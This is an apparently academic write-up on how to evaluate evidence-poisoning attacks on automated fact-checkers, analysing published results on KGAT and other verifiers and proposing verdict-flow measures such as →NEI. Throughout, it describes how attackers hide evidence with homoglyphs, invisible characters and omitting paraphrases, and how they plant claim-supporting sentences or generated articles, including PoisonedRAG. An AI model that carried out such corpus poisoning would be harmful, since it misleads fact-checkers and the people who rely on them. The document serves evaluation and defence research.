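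Du and colleagues also tested how much of the harm came from the planted sentences themselves and how much from losing the sentences they displaced. They swapped the planted sentences for random ones from FEVER's own collection, which removed the false content but left the displaced sentences missing. KGAT's accuracy loss shrank from 30 to 6.6 points on refuted claims and from 53 to 7.7 points on NEI claims, so most of the damage came from what the planted sentences stated. This control takes more work than computing gold-evidence recall, but it measures how much displacement reduces accuracy as well as how often it happens.

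### Does retrieval predict damage?

Du and colleagues found that, within a single attack, accuracy fell steadily as the number of planted sentences retrieved for a claim rose. But the drop was far from proportional to that number. A single planted sentence, at most a fifth of the evidence given to KGAT's verifier, caused about four fifths of the full attack's damage on refuted claims and over nine tenths on NEI claims.

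Diluting the planted sentence did not help either. When KGAT's verifier read ten sentences instead of five, one planted sentence fell from 20 to 10 per cent of the evidence. The loss on refuted claims barely changed, from 23.9 to 23.7 points, and the loss on NEI claims rose slightly, from 49.5 to 50.8. For a verifier like this, the share of claims with at least one planted sentence retrieved may be a better warning than the average contamination share.

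Retrieval of altered evidence should be counted at the sentence stage, because document counts can be misleading. As a comparison, Du and colleagues replaced the Grover articles with 74 million real online news documents. At least one news document was retrieved for 99 per cent of claims, against 87 per cent for Grover. At the sentence stage, the figures were 17 per cent for news and 65 per cent for Grover, apparently as shares of the selected sentences. KGAT's overall accuracy was 67.1 per cent with the news and 29.0 per cent with Grover, so anyone judging by document counts would have mistaken the news for the more dangerous attack.

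The comparison makes Grover look somewhat more effective than it is. FEVER's document retriever looks up Wikipedia pages by name, so the researchers had to assume that it would find a planted document that mentioned the right names. Grover also copied the claim word for word in about 20 per cent of cases. But retrieval was not the only difference, because the news did less damage than Grover's text even on claims where every retrieved sentence was news. The news articles were not written to support the claims. For a claim that the wrestling event Starrcade began in 1988, one article contained a sentence about a wrestler losing there in 1998.

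The effect of a given level of contamination also depends on the verifier. Du and colleagues tested the verifiers of KGAT and MLA with each other's retrievers. For both verifiers, using MLA's retriever instead of KGAT's lowered contamination by 12 points. Accuracy on refuted claims rose by 7 points with KGAT's verifier and by 48 points with MLA's. Du and colleagues suspect that the verifiers had overfitted to their own retrievers in training, so some of MLA's gain may come from familiar evidence rather than cleaner evidence.

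Planted text can even help the system. When Du and colleagues attacked supported claims with articles generated from counterclaims, KGAT's accuracy rose from 86.2 to 87.5 per cent. One counterclaim to "Bessie Smith was a singer" was "Bessie Smith was a vegetarian", and Grover used it to generate a passage that placed her in a choir. Retrieving that passage would raise the contamination share as much as retrieving one that misled the system.

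*PoisonedRAG* shows that planted texts can be retrieved more often yet mislead the system less. When five texts were planted and five retrieved, copies of the question filled every place, but the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 3 per cent of questions. False passages without the question attached filled about half the places, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 69 per cent of questions. He and colleagues found a smaller mismatch of this kind on DEFAME, where the attack with the slightly lower contamination share succeeded more often.

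Copies of the question fail because they assert nothing, but a copy of a claim makes an assertion and should be just as easy to retrieve. When Du and colleagues appended the claim to relevant Wikipedia articles, KGAT's accuracy on "not enough information" claims fell to 0.02 per cent.

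## Where did the changed verdicts go?

To see which verdicts replaced the original ones, an evaluator records each claim's verdict before and after the attack and arranges the pairs in a table, with a row for each earlier verdict and a column for each later one. Accuracy measures only how often a system is right, and retrieval counts measure only what evidence its verifier received.

With three labels, the table has nine cells. Three contain the claims whose verdict stayed the same. The other six contain the changes: two inversions (SUP to REF and REF to SUP), two kinds of move to NEI, and two kinds of move out of NEI. For N claims, the main measures are:

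Change rate = changed verdicts ÷ N

Inversion rate = (SUP to REF + REF to SUP) ÷ N

NEI-move rate = (SUP to NEI + REF to NEI) ÷ N

→NEI = (SUP to NEI + REF to NEI) ÷ changed verdicts

None of these measures requires the correct label, so an evaluator could compute them on unannotated claims. The correct label is needed to tell damage from correction, because a move from REF to SUP is an error on a false claim and a correction on a true one. Where labels exist, it is best to make a separate table for each correct label.

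Du and colleagues published this kind of verdict flow for CorefBERT. After they planted generated articles, many verdicts changed from REF or NEI to SUP, and other changes were rare. They took this as confirmation that the attack worked as intended, which the fall in accuracy alone could not have shown.

### Three attacks on 100 true claims

Suppose a system labels 100 true claims SUP. Attack A changes 40 of these verdicts, 36 to NEI and 4 to REF. Attack B also changes 40, but 4 to NEI and 36 to REF. Attack C changes only 5, all to NEI. The table gives the results as percentages.

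| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| Change rate | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Inversion rate | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| NEI-move rate | 36 | 4 | 5 |
| →NEI | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The system is equally accurate under A and B, but A mostly makes it label true claims "not enough information", while B mostly makes it label them false. →NEI clearly separates the two. It also ranks C first, although C does the least damage.

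The NEI-move rate has the opposite weakness. It is nearly the same for B and C, even though B changed eight times as many verdicts. →NEI gives the direction of the changes and the NEI-move rate gives the number of moves to NEI relative to all claims, so a study should report both. They are linked by the change rate:

NEI-move rate = change rate × →NEI

For A, this is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Any two of the three values give the third.

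Papers do not always state the denominator. Abdelnabi and Fritz describe →NEI as the "ratio of predictions that changed to NEI", which could mean a share of all claims or a share of changed predictions. Their results show that it is a share of changed predictions. Under one camouflaging attack, →NEI was 73.6 per cent, yet KGAT still judged 68.9 per cent of supported claims and 65.4 per cent of refuted ones correctly. If 73.6 per cent of all those claims had moved to NEI, accuracy could not have exceeded 26.4 per cent.

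Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because reordering the options can change a language model's answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a common score for this bias is the product of two quantities: the share of questions whose answer changes, and how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters A, B, C and so on. A model that often changes its answer and mildly prefers one letter can therefore get the same score as a model that rarely changes its answer but strongly prefers one letter. The paper compares two remedies that reduced the effect on accuracy by similar amounts, although one removed about a third of the changing answers and the other removed almost none. It recommends reporting both quantities alongside accuracy.

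Accuracy-based measures can also fail to distinguish between different verdict changes when there is no attacker. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes the sentences that a verifier cites and has it judge the claim again. One of the paper's measures is the proportion of the original accuracy lost after the first removal. A verifier that switches from SUP to NEI scores the same on this measure as one that switches from SUP to REF, although only the switch to NEI is a sensible response to missing evidence.

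### Verdicts that were already wrong

In the example so far, every verdict was right before the attack, so every change was a loss. Now add 25 true claims that the system had misjudged, 15 as NEI and 10 as REF. Suppose that attack A happens to turn 12 of these into SUP and moves 3 from REF to NEI. The full table for A is then:

| Before the attack | SUP after | REF after | NEI after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
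| SUP | 60 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| REF | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| NEI | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 72 | 9 | 44 | 125 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 57.6 per cent, a net loss of 28 correct verdicts. But 55 verdicts changed, nearly twice as many. The 28 is what remains after subtracting 12 corrections from 40 losses, and the 3 moves between wrong verdicts do not affect it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls corrections "fixes" and losses "breaks", which gives a simple formula for the net change:

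Change in accuracy = (fixes − breaks) ÷ N

Here that is (12 − 40) ÷ 125, or −22.4 percentage points. Reporting the fixes and breaks as well as the result shows both the gross and the net change.

Many answers can change even when accuracy barely does. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed versions of the same models. Accuracy usually differed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of change nearly cancelled out because wrong answers changed more easily. The models' first and second choices were closer in probability on questions they got wrong. In one test, compression changed 13.2 per cent of a model's wrong answers and 5.0 per cent of its right ones.

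If fact-checkers behave in the same way, initially wrong verdicts will change more often than initially right ones. An evaluator can check this by calculating a separate change rate for each group, as *Are You Sure?* (2023) does in an experiment that challenges language models on their answers. In the example, the rates are 40 per cent for the initially right verdicts and 60 per cent (15 of 25) for the wrong ones.

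Dutta and colleagues leave changes from one wrong answer to another out of their main count, partly because users may care less about them. Users of a fact-checker have good reason to care about these changes, because the verdict on a false claim can move from NEI to SUP. Both verdicts are wrong, so accuracy stays the same, but the system now endorses the false claim.

The added claims also lower →NEI from 90 to 70.9 per cent (39 of 55), although the attack has the same effect on the original 100. This is partly because 10 of the changed verdicts started as NEI, so they could not move to it. In a planting test on NEI claims that the system first judges correctly, →NEI would be zero whatever the attack did. A fairer version counts only changes from SUP or REF, which gives 39 of 45, or 86.7 per cent. Moves out of NEI can go in a separate figure.

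Readers can't calculate these measures if a paper publishes only the totals for each verdict. The totals show that NEI verdicts rose by 29, from 15 to 44, but not that 39 verdicts changed to NEI and 10 changed from NEI to another verdict.

### How many changed verdicts are enough?

Only changed verdicts count towards →NEI, so it can rest on very few claims. For attack C, it rests on five. The simplest confidence interval for a result of 5 out of 5 runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which is absurdly certain. The Wilson interval is better suited to small samples:

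[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed →NEI, n is the number of changed verdicts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. When every change is to NEI, the lower bound simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²). For C, this is 5 ÷ 8.84, or about 57 per cent.

The intervals are 77 to 96 per cent for A, 4 to 23 for B and 57 to 100 for C. A and C are therefore both distinguishable from B, but there is no good reason to think that C's true →NEI is higher than A's. An attack would need at least 35 changed verdicts, all to NEI, for its lower bound to reach 90 per cent.

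These intervals assume that the claims are independent. In FEVER, several claims can depend on the same Wikipedia sentence, and camouflaging that sentence may change all their verdicts together. The real uncertainty is then larger. One remedy is to resample whole groups of related claims. Ok and colleagues similarly resample whole models, because results from the same model are also related.

The fall in accuracy needs a different test because the two figures come from the same claims. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that McNemar's test suits such paired results better than a test for the difference between two proportions. McNemar's test uses only the claims that were right in one run and wrong in the other. With b losses and c corrections, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026),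 which also uses Wilson intervals, is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For the table of 125 claims, this is (40 − 12 − 1)² ÷ 52, or 14.0. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 losses and corrections in total. This version treats each loss or correction as a fair coin toss. Attack C caused five losses and no corrections. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25 per cent, so C's effect is not quite significant at the 5 per cent level.

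A and B both leave 60 correct verdicts, so McNemar's test on accuracy cannot distinguish them. An evaluator can instead apply the test to whether each final verdict is NEI. A produces 36 NEI verdicts and B produces 4. The test statistic is at least 24 regardless of how much the affected claims overlap, so the difference is clearly significant.

The test can mislead if a study includes only claims that the system first judged correctly. Any random change of verdict on those claims makes a correct verdict wrong, so accuracy would tend to fall even if the attack had no effect. Such a study needs an estimate of how many verdicts would have changed without the attack.

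### Running the system again without an attack

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) showed through repeated runs that fact-checkers using large language models can give different verdicts on the same input. Researchers often try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero, but this may not be enough. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) used a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, and still found that accuracy varied across 20 identical runs.

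Studies outside fact-checking give some idea of how often a model's verdict changes when it judges the same input again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a language model judged each of 774 inputs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 per cent of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another model judged 82 pairs twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71, or 86.6 per cent. With this much variation, five verdicts in 100 could easily change without an attack.

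A before-and-after table from two runs of the system on the original claims and evidence shows how many verdicts change without an attack. If the second run changes 8 of the 100 verdicts, 7 of them to NEI, then Attack C's 5 changes are no evidence that it had any effect. Attack A still has 32 more changes than the rerun, including 29 more to NEI. Subtracting the rerun's changes gives only an approximate result, because the attack may also affect some of the claims whose verdicts would have changed anyway.

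The labels that verdicts change to in the rerun matter as well as the number of changes. Random changes tend to happen where two labels are hard to tell apart, and *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that the boundary between "refuted" and "not enough information" is blurred in all the datasets it covers. If a system is inconsistent at that boundary, claims first judged REF will sometimes become NEI without any attack. An attack that had no effect could then have a high →NEI and look like successful camouflaging.

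More than two runs give a better estimate of this variation, but some measures depend on the number of runs. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, runs each input three times and reports the share of claims that receive the same verdict every time. With eight runs, that share would usually be lower for the same system because there would be more chances to disagree. The average disagreement between pairs of runs avoids this problem, and it compares two runs at a time, as does a comparison of one run before an attack with one after it.

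Some researchers remove unstable claims instead. When Abdelnabi and Fritz tested whether their attacks still worked on paraphrased claims, they kept only claims whose verdict stayed the same after paraphrasing alone. After all exclusions, 70 per cent of the data remained. Later changes are then more likely to be due to the attack, but the remaining claims are probably easier. Before the attack, KGAT's accuracy on supported claims was 92.2 per cent in this subset, compared with 89.0 per cent in the full set. The test therefore doesn't measure the damage to less stable claims, which may be the easiest to attack.

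A rerun accounts for randomness but not for the effect of adding text of any kind. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which tests planted news articles on language models that make forecasts, compares the attack with a placebo for this reason. With five planted articles, the share of forecasts that flipped was 41 to 54 percentage points higher than with the placebo. The placebo pushed forecasts upwards, so attacks meant to lower them looked weaker than they were until the researchers subtracted its effect. Du and colleagues' test with random sentences is a similar control for fact-checkers.

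### Two labels or four

→NEI is undefined for a system that can answer only "true" or "false", such as the verifiers in the persuasion study by Leite and colleagues. Every changed verdict in such a system is an inversion. Recording →NEI as zero would be a mistake, because readers could take the zero as a sign of planting.

Combining labels loses information in a similar way. Deng and colleagues note that some frameworks for evaluating language models merge "refuted" and "not enough information" into one "not supported" category. Under that scheme, attacks A and B would have identical tables, each with 40 verdicts changing from "supported" to "not supported".

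A fourth label for conflicting evidence makes a system's →NEI hard to compare with values from three-label systems. The verifier in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is instructed to answer "conflicting" when some passages establish the claim, others directly contradict it, and nothing resolves the disagreement. It is also instructed not to let repeated or copied passages outweigh the other side. If it follows these instructions, a single genuine sentence against a false claim should prevent a SUP verdict, even when many planted sentences support the claim.

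Suppose a planting attack changes 40 REF verdicts on AVeriTeC: 20 to "supported", 16 to "conflicting evidence" and 4 to "not enough evidence". →NEI is 10 per cent if only "not enough evidence" counts, and 50 per cent if "conflicting evidence" counts too. A three-label system would have to give the 16 conflicting cases another label. →NEI would then be 50 per cent if they all became NEI, 10 per cent if they all became SUP, and 17 per cent if they all stayed REF, because only 24 verdicts would have changed. A study with four labels should therefore give "conflicting evidence" its own row and column.

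Even a plain NEI verdict can come from more than one step. Some fact-checkers validate the verifier's verdict before returning it, and this step can replace the verdict with an abstention. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* counts these abstentions separately from the verifier's own. If an attack mainly causes the validation step to replace verdicts, →NEI will rise even though the verifier still outputs SUP or REF.

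## Do the measures tell hidden evidence from planted evidence?

Attack recall should be low and →NEI high when an attacker hides evidence, and the reverse when an attacker plants it. Abdelnabi and Fritz measured both, along with accuracy, for 15 versions of their attacks on KGAT. →NEI separated the two kinds of attack by a wide margin, and attack recall by a narrow one. Neither measure reliably showed how much damage an attack did.

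In the slides for their conference talk, Abdelnabi and Fritz show both attacks on one false claim, "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk". The genuine evidence names the television show's two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. The camouflaged version keeps their professions but drops their names ("The show has a comedian and a rapper as hosts"), which changes the verdict to NEI. The planted version lists Yoo Jae Suk as a host, which changes the verdict to SUP.

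### How the experiment worked

The main tests used FEVER's development set, with about 6,000 claims per label, and a version of KGAT built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. To camouflage evidence, the attacker replaced the retriever's top-ranked sentences for a claim, up to five of them, with altered versions. To plant evidence, the attacker added two sentences to the collection without changing the existing ones. KGAT then searched the changed collection and gave a new verdict.

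The attacker had a copy of KGAT's retriever but not its verifier, so some attacks used a simpler substitute that checked a claim against one sentence at a time. The attacker never needed to know which sentences the annotators had marked as gold evidence.

The camouflaging attacks change a sentence in different ways. "Lexical variation" swaps words for near-synonyms, and "contextualised replacement" uses a language model to choose substitutes that fit the sentence. Homoglyph edits replace letters with lookalike characters that BERT does not recognise. A related attack inserts invisible deletion characters. "Omitting paraphrase" rewords the sentence to leave out the fact that decides the claim, and "omitting generate" replaces the sentence with a different one on a similar topic.

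The two main planting attacks are "claim-aligned rewriting", which edits an existing sentence until it agrees with the false claim, and "supporting generation", which writes a new sentence from the claim alone. In the filtered versions, the attacker generates many candidates and plants the ones a stand-in model scores highest. The table gives results for most of the attacks, in per cent. A dash means the attack did not apply to that label.

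| Attack | Attack recall | →NEI | SUP accuracy | REF accuracy | NEI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 89.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| **Camouflaging** | | | | | |
| Lexical variation | 42.1 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 65.4 | – |
| Contextualised replacement | 30.3 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 59.7 | – |
| Homoglyphs aimed at the verifier, up to 5 changes | 55.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 | 50.3 | – |
| Deletion characters aimed at the verifier, up to 5 changes | 60.5 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 49.7 | – |
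| Homoglyphs aimed at the retriever, up to 5 changes | 31.5 | 88.9 | 62.3 | 60.5 | – |
| Homoglyphs aimed at the retriever, up to 12 changes | 16.5 | 90.1 | 25.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Omitting paraphrase | 54.4 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 54.3 | – |
| Omitting generate | 30.9 | 87.9 | 29.9 | 46.8 | – |
| **Planting** | | | | | |
| Rewriting | 95.2 | 4.4 | – | 51.2 | – |
| Rewriting, filtered with the verifier | 94.4 | 1.8 | – | 38.4 | – |
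| Rewriting, filtered with the retriever | 99.1 | 1.8 | – | 43.7 | – |
| Supporting generation | 70.1 | 11.4 | – | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Supporting generation, filtered with the verifier | 85.7 | 3.8 | – | 42.0 | 32.2 |

### A wide gap and a narrow one

Across all 15 versions, →NEI ranged from 69.3 to 90.1 per cent for camouflaging and from 1.8 to 11.4 per cent for planting, so any cut-off between 12 and 69 per cent would separate the two attacks. Attack recall ranged from 16.5 to 60.5 per cent for camouflaging and from 70.1 to 99.1 per cent for planting, which leaves a gap of about 10 points for a cut-off. A slightly weaker camouflaging attack, or planted sentences that matched the claim less well, could easily close that gap.

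The low →NEI for planting also puts a lower bound on the share of false claims that KGAT labelled SUP. Rewriting filtered with the verifier lowered accuracy on refuted claims by 32.8 points, so at least 32.8 per cent of these claims lost a correct REF verdict. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those verdicts became SUP or NEI. But only 1.8 per cent of the changed verdicts became NEI, which is at most 1.8 per cent of all the claims, so at least 31 of every 100 refuted claims went from REF to SUP.

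Some of the rows are not fully comparable. Supporting generation covers NEI claims as well as refuted ones, and a claim that KGAT already labelled NEI cannot move to NEI. If the published 11.4 per cent pools both labels, and all the moves to NEI came from refuted claims, then →NEI on refuted claims alone would be roughly 25 per cent, and about 9 per cent for the filtered version. Both values are still far below the lowest value for camouflaging.

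Lexical variation was designed to reverse verdicts by searching for wording that would make the stand-in verifier call a supported claim refuted, or a refuted claim supported. But nearly three quarters of the verdicts it changed became NEI. →NEI therefore measures an attack's effect, which may differ from the attacker's aim. Abdelnabi and Fritz justify calling this attack camouflaging partly by its low recall, so the attack is weak evidence that low recall identifies camouflaging.

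The planting rows also cover only attempts to make KGAT return SUP. In the smaller test with counterclaims to true claims, KGAT's verdict often stayed the same even when it had retrieved evidence against the claim. For the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, three of the five sentences KGAT retrieved were planted ones that credited Columbia Pictures, yet its verdict stayed SUP and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. A claim like this raises attack recall but does not affect →NEI, because the verdict did not change.

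### What is 83.6 per cent a share of?

The row for homoglyphs aimed at the verifier confirms that →NEI is a share of changed verdicts rather than of all verdicts. KGAT was still right on about 45 per cent of supported and refuted claims, so at most 55 per cent of all verdicts could have been NEI, well below the published 83.6 per cent. The planting rows can't confirm this, because an →NEI of 1.8 per cent is possible with either denominator.

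The pooled figure also reflects true claims more than false ones. KGAT lost 59.1 points on supported claims and 24.4 on refuted ones under "Omitting generate", so about 71 per cent of the net loss came from supported claims. If the net losses equal the number of changed verdicts, and every changed verdict on a supported claim became NEI, then the pooled →NEI of 87.9 per cent would mean that only about 59 per cent of the changed verdicts on refuted claims became NEI. The real share may well be higher, but the published total does not rule this one out. A separate →NEI figure for refuted claims would be more useful to someone worried about false claims getting through.

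### How many verdicts moved to NEI?

Abdelnabi and Fritz did not publish the NEI-move rate, or the change rate needed to calculate it. A rough estimate is possible from the numbers they did publish:

Estimated NEI-move rate = mean fall in accuracy × →NEI

Lexical variation lowered accuracy by 20.1 points on supported claims and 5.8 on refuted ones, a mean of about 13 points. Multiplying that mean by the attack's →NEI value, 0.736, gives an estimate that about 9.5 per cent of the claims moved to NEI. For "omitting generate", the mean fall is 41.8 points and the estimate is about 37 per cent. The two attacks' →NEI values are within 15 points of each other, but "omitting generate" apparently moved almost four times as many claims.

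This calculation uses the net change in accuracy in place of the gross number of changed verdicts. The gross number can be larger but not smaller, so the estimate is a minimum. The NEI-move rate can be at most the error rate after the attack, because every NEI verdict on a supported or refuted claim is an error. The table gives both limits as percentages of all supported and refuted claims.

| Attack | →NEI | Mean fall in accuracy | Fewest claims moved to NEI | Most claims moved to NEI |
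|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variation | 73.6 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 32.9 |
| Homoglyphs, verifier, up to 5 | 83.6 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 55.1 |
| Homoglyphs, retriever, up to 5 | 88.9 | 18.7 | 16.6 | 38.6 |
| Homoglyphs, retriever, up to 12 | 90.1 | 45.9 | 41.3 | 65.8 |
| Omitting generate | 87.9 | 41.8 | 36.7 | 61.7 |

The limits are wide, but some attacks can still be ranked. "Omitting generate" must have moved more claims to NEI than lexical variation did, because its minimum is above lexical variation's maximum. For the same reason, the attack on the retriever must have moved more claims to NEI with 12 changes than with 5, although →NEI rose by only 1.2 points. Homoglyphs aimed at the verifier cannot be ranked against homoglyphs aimed at the retriever with 5 changes, because their ranges overlap.

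### Two routes to "not enough information"

A camouflaged sentence can lead to an NEI verdict in two ways. The retriever may fail to return the sentence, or it may return the sentence in a form that the verifier cannot use. Both can produce a high →NEI, but only the first lowers attack recall.

The two homoglyph attacks with up to 5 changes show the difference. When the edits targeted the retriever, only 31.5 per cent of the altered sentences were retrieved, but accuracy on supported claims was 62.3 per cent. When the edits targeted the verifier, 55.2 per cent were retrieved and accuracy was 39.6 per cent. Ranking the two by attack recall would therefore make the retriever attack seem the better camouflage, although it did less damage.

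Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute this to the words each attack changes. The attack on the retriever tends to alter words the sentence shares with the claim, including unimportant ones such as prepositions. The attack on the verifier is better at finding the words that decide the verdict, whether or not they appear in the claim.

For example, a system might check the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon against a sentence that places it in Paris. If the edits make "Paris" unreadable to the model, the sentence may still rank high because it matches the claim on "Eiffel Tower", but it no longer gives a usable location. If the edits make "Eiffel Tower" unreadable, the sentence should rank lower, but if it stays in the top five, the verifier can still read "Paris".

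"Omitting paraphrase" is an example of the second route that uses no odd characters. For the false claim that Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers, the original evidence gave the producer's real name. The paraphrase was "Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario." It is reasonable for a retriever to return that sentence, since it is about the right person, but it omits his real name and so doesn't help with the claim. Across all claims, KGAT retrieved 54.4 per cent of these paraphrases.

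Accuracy on supported claims was almost the same under contextualised replacement (50.7 per cent) as under "omitting paraphrase" (51.0 per cent). But contextualised replacement had much lower attack recall, at 30.3 per cent, and a much lower →NEI, at 69.3 against 83.8 per cent. One reason may be that swapping words can add new facts as well as remove old ones. In one example, a sentence about a single parliament "for England and Scotland" became one about a single legislature "for Britain and Ireland". A verifier could reasonably read that as contradicting a claim about England and Scotland, and answer REF instead of NEI.

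### Which altered sentences came back?

Attack recall weights every altered sentence equally, although most of them may not be gold evidence. An attack could push four incidental sentences out of the top five and leave the decisive one in place. Its recall would be 20 per cent, which looks like good camouflage, but the verdict would probably not change.

A test that let the attacker alter fewer sentences suggests that one sentence often matters more than the rest. When the attacker could alter only the top-ranked sentence, homoglyph edits lowered KGAT's mean accuracy on supported and refuted claims from 80.1 to 53.7 per cent. Altering up to five sentences lowered it to 45.0 per cent, so altering the top-ranked sentence alone produced about three quarters of the drop. Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute this partly to FEVER's claims often having very little gold evidence.

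The two homoglyph attacks also altered different sets of sentences. The attack on the retriever edited all five of the top results. The attack on the verifier edited only sentences from which the stand-in verifier had reached the right verdict before any edit, because the others gave no correct verdict to change. These sentences were probably more relevant on average and may have been harder to push out of the top five. This could explain part of the difference between 55.2 and 31.5 per cent.

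Evaluators could avoid the problem by reporting attack recall separately for altered gold sentences. They could also split →NEI by whether KGAT retrieved such a sentence. The attack worked mainly through the retriever if most moves to NEI happened when KGAT retrieved no altered gold sentence, and mainly through the verifier if most happened when it did retrieve one. This requires records for each claim, which the published totals don't provide.

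The results for other verifiers give some indirect evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran the same altered evidence through CorefBERT and a version of it built on RoBERTa, a larger and later model with a different vocabulary. Switching to the RoBERTa version should weaken attacks that confuse the verifier more than attacks that mislead the retriever. The table gives the fall in accuracy on supported claims, in percentage points.

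| Attack | CorefBERT | RoBERTa version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs aimed at the verifier, up to 12 changes | 53.9 | 40.2 | −13.7 |
| Homoglyphs aimed at the retriever, up to 12 changes | 60.9 | 55.2 | −5.7 |
| Omitting generate | 57.3 | 60.6 | +3.3 |

The attack on the verifier lost about a quarter of its effect, and the attack on the retriever lost less than a tenth. "Omitting generate" lost nothing, as expected, because no verifier can read a fact that is missing from the text. The new verifier was also larger, so vocabulary may not be the only cause, but the order of the losses fits the two routes. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not report attack recall or →NEI for these verifiers.

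### When the original stays in the collection

The main results compare camouflaging under "replace" access with planting under "add" access, so the attacks differ in access as well as goal. Planting did nearly the same damage under either kind of access, but camouflaging had almost no effect under "add".

Abdelnabi and Fritz published no attack recall or →NEI for camouflaging under "add", but both measures could be misleading there. Attack recall would probably be low, because the disguised copies would have to compete with originals that match the claim better. The few verdicts that did change might mostly become NEI. Successful camouflaging produces the same values under "replace", but under "add" the attack would have hidden no evidence.

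A low attack recall therefore indicates hidden evidence only if the attacker removed the original sentence. When the original is still in the collection, the measure to use is gold-evidence recall, which shows directly whether the retriever still finds it.

The attacker did not need KGAT's own retriever to camouflage evidence under "replace". Homoglyph edits aimed at the verifier left mean accuracy at about 45 per cent with either the original retriever or a separately trained copy, and at 47 per cent with ESIM, the older and weaker retriever. That test also lacks attack recall and →NEI, so it shows that the attack still lowered accuracy with other retrievers, but not whether it did so in the same way.

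### Do the results hold for reworded claims?

People may check a claim in a different wording from the one an attacker tailored the evidence to. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore kept the altered evidence fixed, paraphrased the claims, and ran KGAT's retriever and verifier again. They used only claims whose verdict stayed the same after paraphrasing when there was no attack. The table gives results in per cent for the original and paraphrased claims.

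| Attack | SUP accuracy: original / reworded | REF accuracy: original / reworded | →NEI: original / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.2 / 92.2 | 71.2 / 71.2 | – |
| Homoglyphs aimed at the verifier | 41.1 / 44.8 | 51.6 / 46.6 | 84.9 / 87.1 |
| Homoglyphs aimed at the retriever | 27.0 / 27.6 | 44.5 / 38.3 | 93.3 / 93.5 |
| Omitting paraphrase | 54.9 / 61.6 | 56.7 / 53.7 | 88.8 / 89.1 |
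| Claim-aligned rewriting | – | 40.5 / 39.1 | 1.4 / 2.1 |
| Supporting generation | – | 44.1 / 41.3 | 1.7 / 2.2 |

→NEI changed by no more than 2.2 points for any attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz take this as a sign that the attacks achieve their goals consistently rather than causing random changes. That seems right for →NEI. They did not publish attack recall for the reworded claims, and it seems more likely to change, because rewording alters which words a sentence shares with the claim.

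Rewording affected accuracy more than the mean over both labels suggests. For homoglyphs aimed at the verifier, it moved the mean only from 46.4 to 45.7 per cent, but it raised accuracy on supported claims by 3.7 points and lowered it on refuted claims by 5.0. The other two camouflaging attacks show the same pattern, which the paper does not explain. Rewording apparently made the attacks somewhat weaker on true claims and stronger on false ones, and an evaluator who pooled the labels would miss this.

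The rewording was also mild. Abdelnabi and Fritz required each paraphrase to keep every name in the claim, and chose the candidate that the retriever scored as closest to the original. For example, "Fox 2000 Pictures released the film Soul Food" became "The film Soul Food was released by Fox 2000 Pictures." The test does not cover claims that leave out the name, such as a post about "the big iron tower everyone photographs", for which finding evidence would be much harder. Some of the chosen paraphrases also changed the claim's meaning. A claim that Charles Manson "has been proven innocent of all crimes" became the weaker claim that he "has not been proven guilty of any crimes".

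### Verifiers built from large language models

KGAT and the other systems tested date from when fact-checkers were usually built on BERT. In their talk, Abdelnabi and Fritz noted that their work predated ChatGPT and suggested that chatbots would make both vague and supportive rewriting easier for attackers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison, measuring attack recall and →NEI for both kinds of attack, on verifiers built from large language models.

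The homoglyph results are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on BERT failing to recognise unusual characters, and the attacks were already less effective against RoBERTa. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that language models can partly filter out character-level noise internally. It tested them on programming and mathematics, so the size of the effect in fact-checking is unknown. The attacks that remove or add information are a better guide, because even a more capable model cannot find a fact that is no longer in the text.

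But a more capable model may already have learned the fact in training. Deng and colleagues found that verifiers built from large language models often kept their original verdict after losing the evidence for it, and attributed this partly to knowledge from training. Camouflaging evidence should then change fewer verdicts than it did with KGAT. →NEI might not show this, because it leaves out every claim whose verdict stayed the same.

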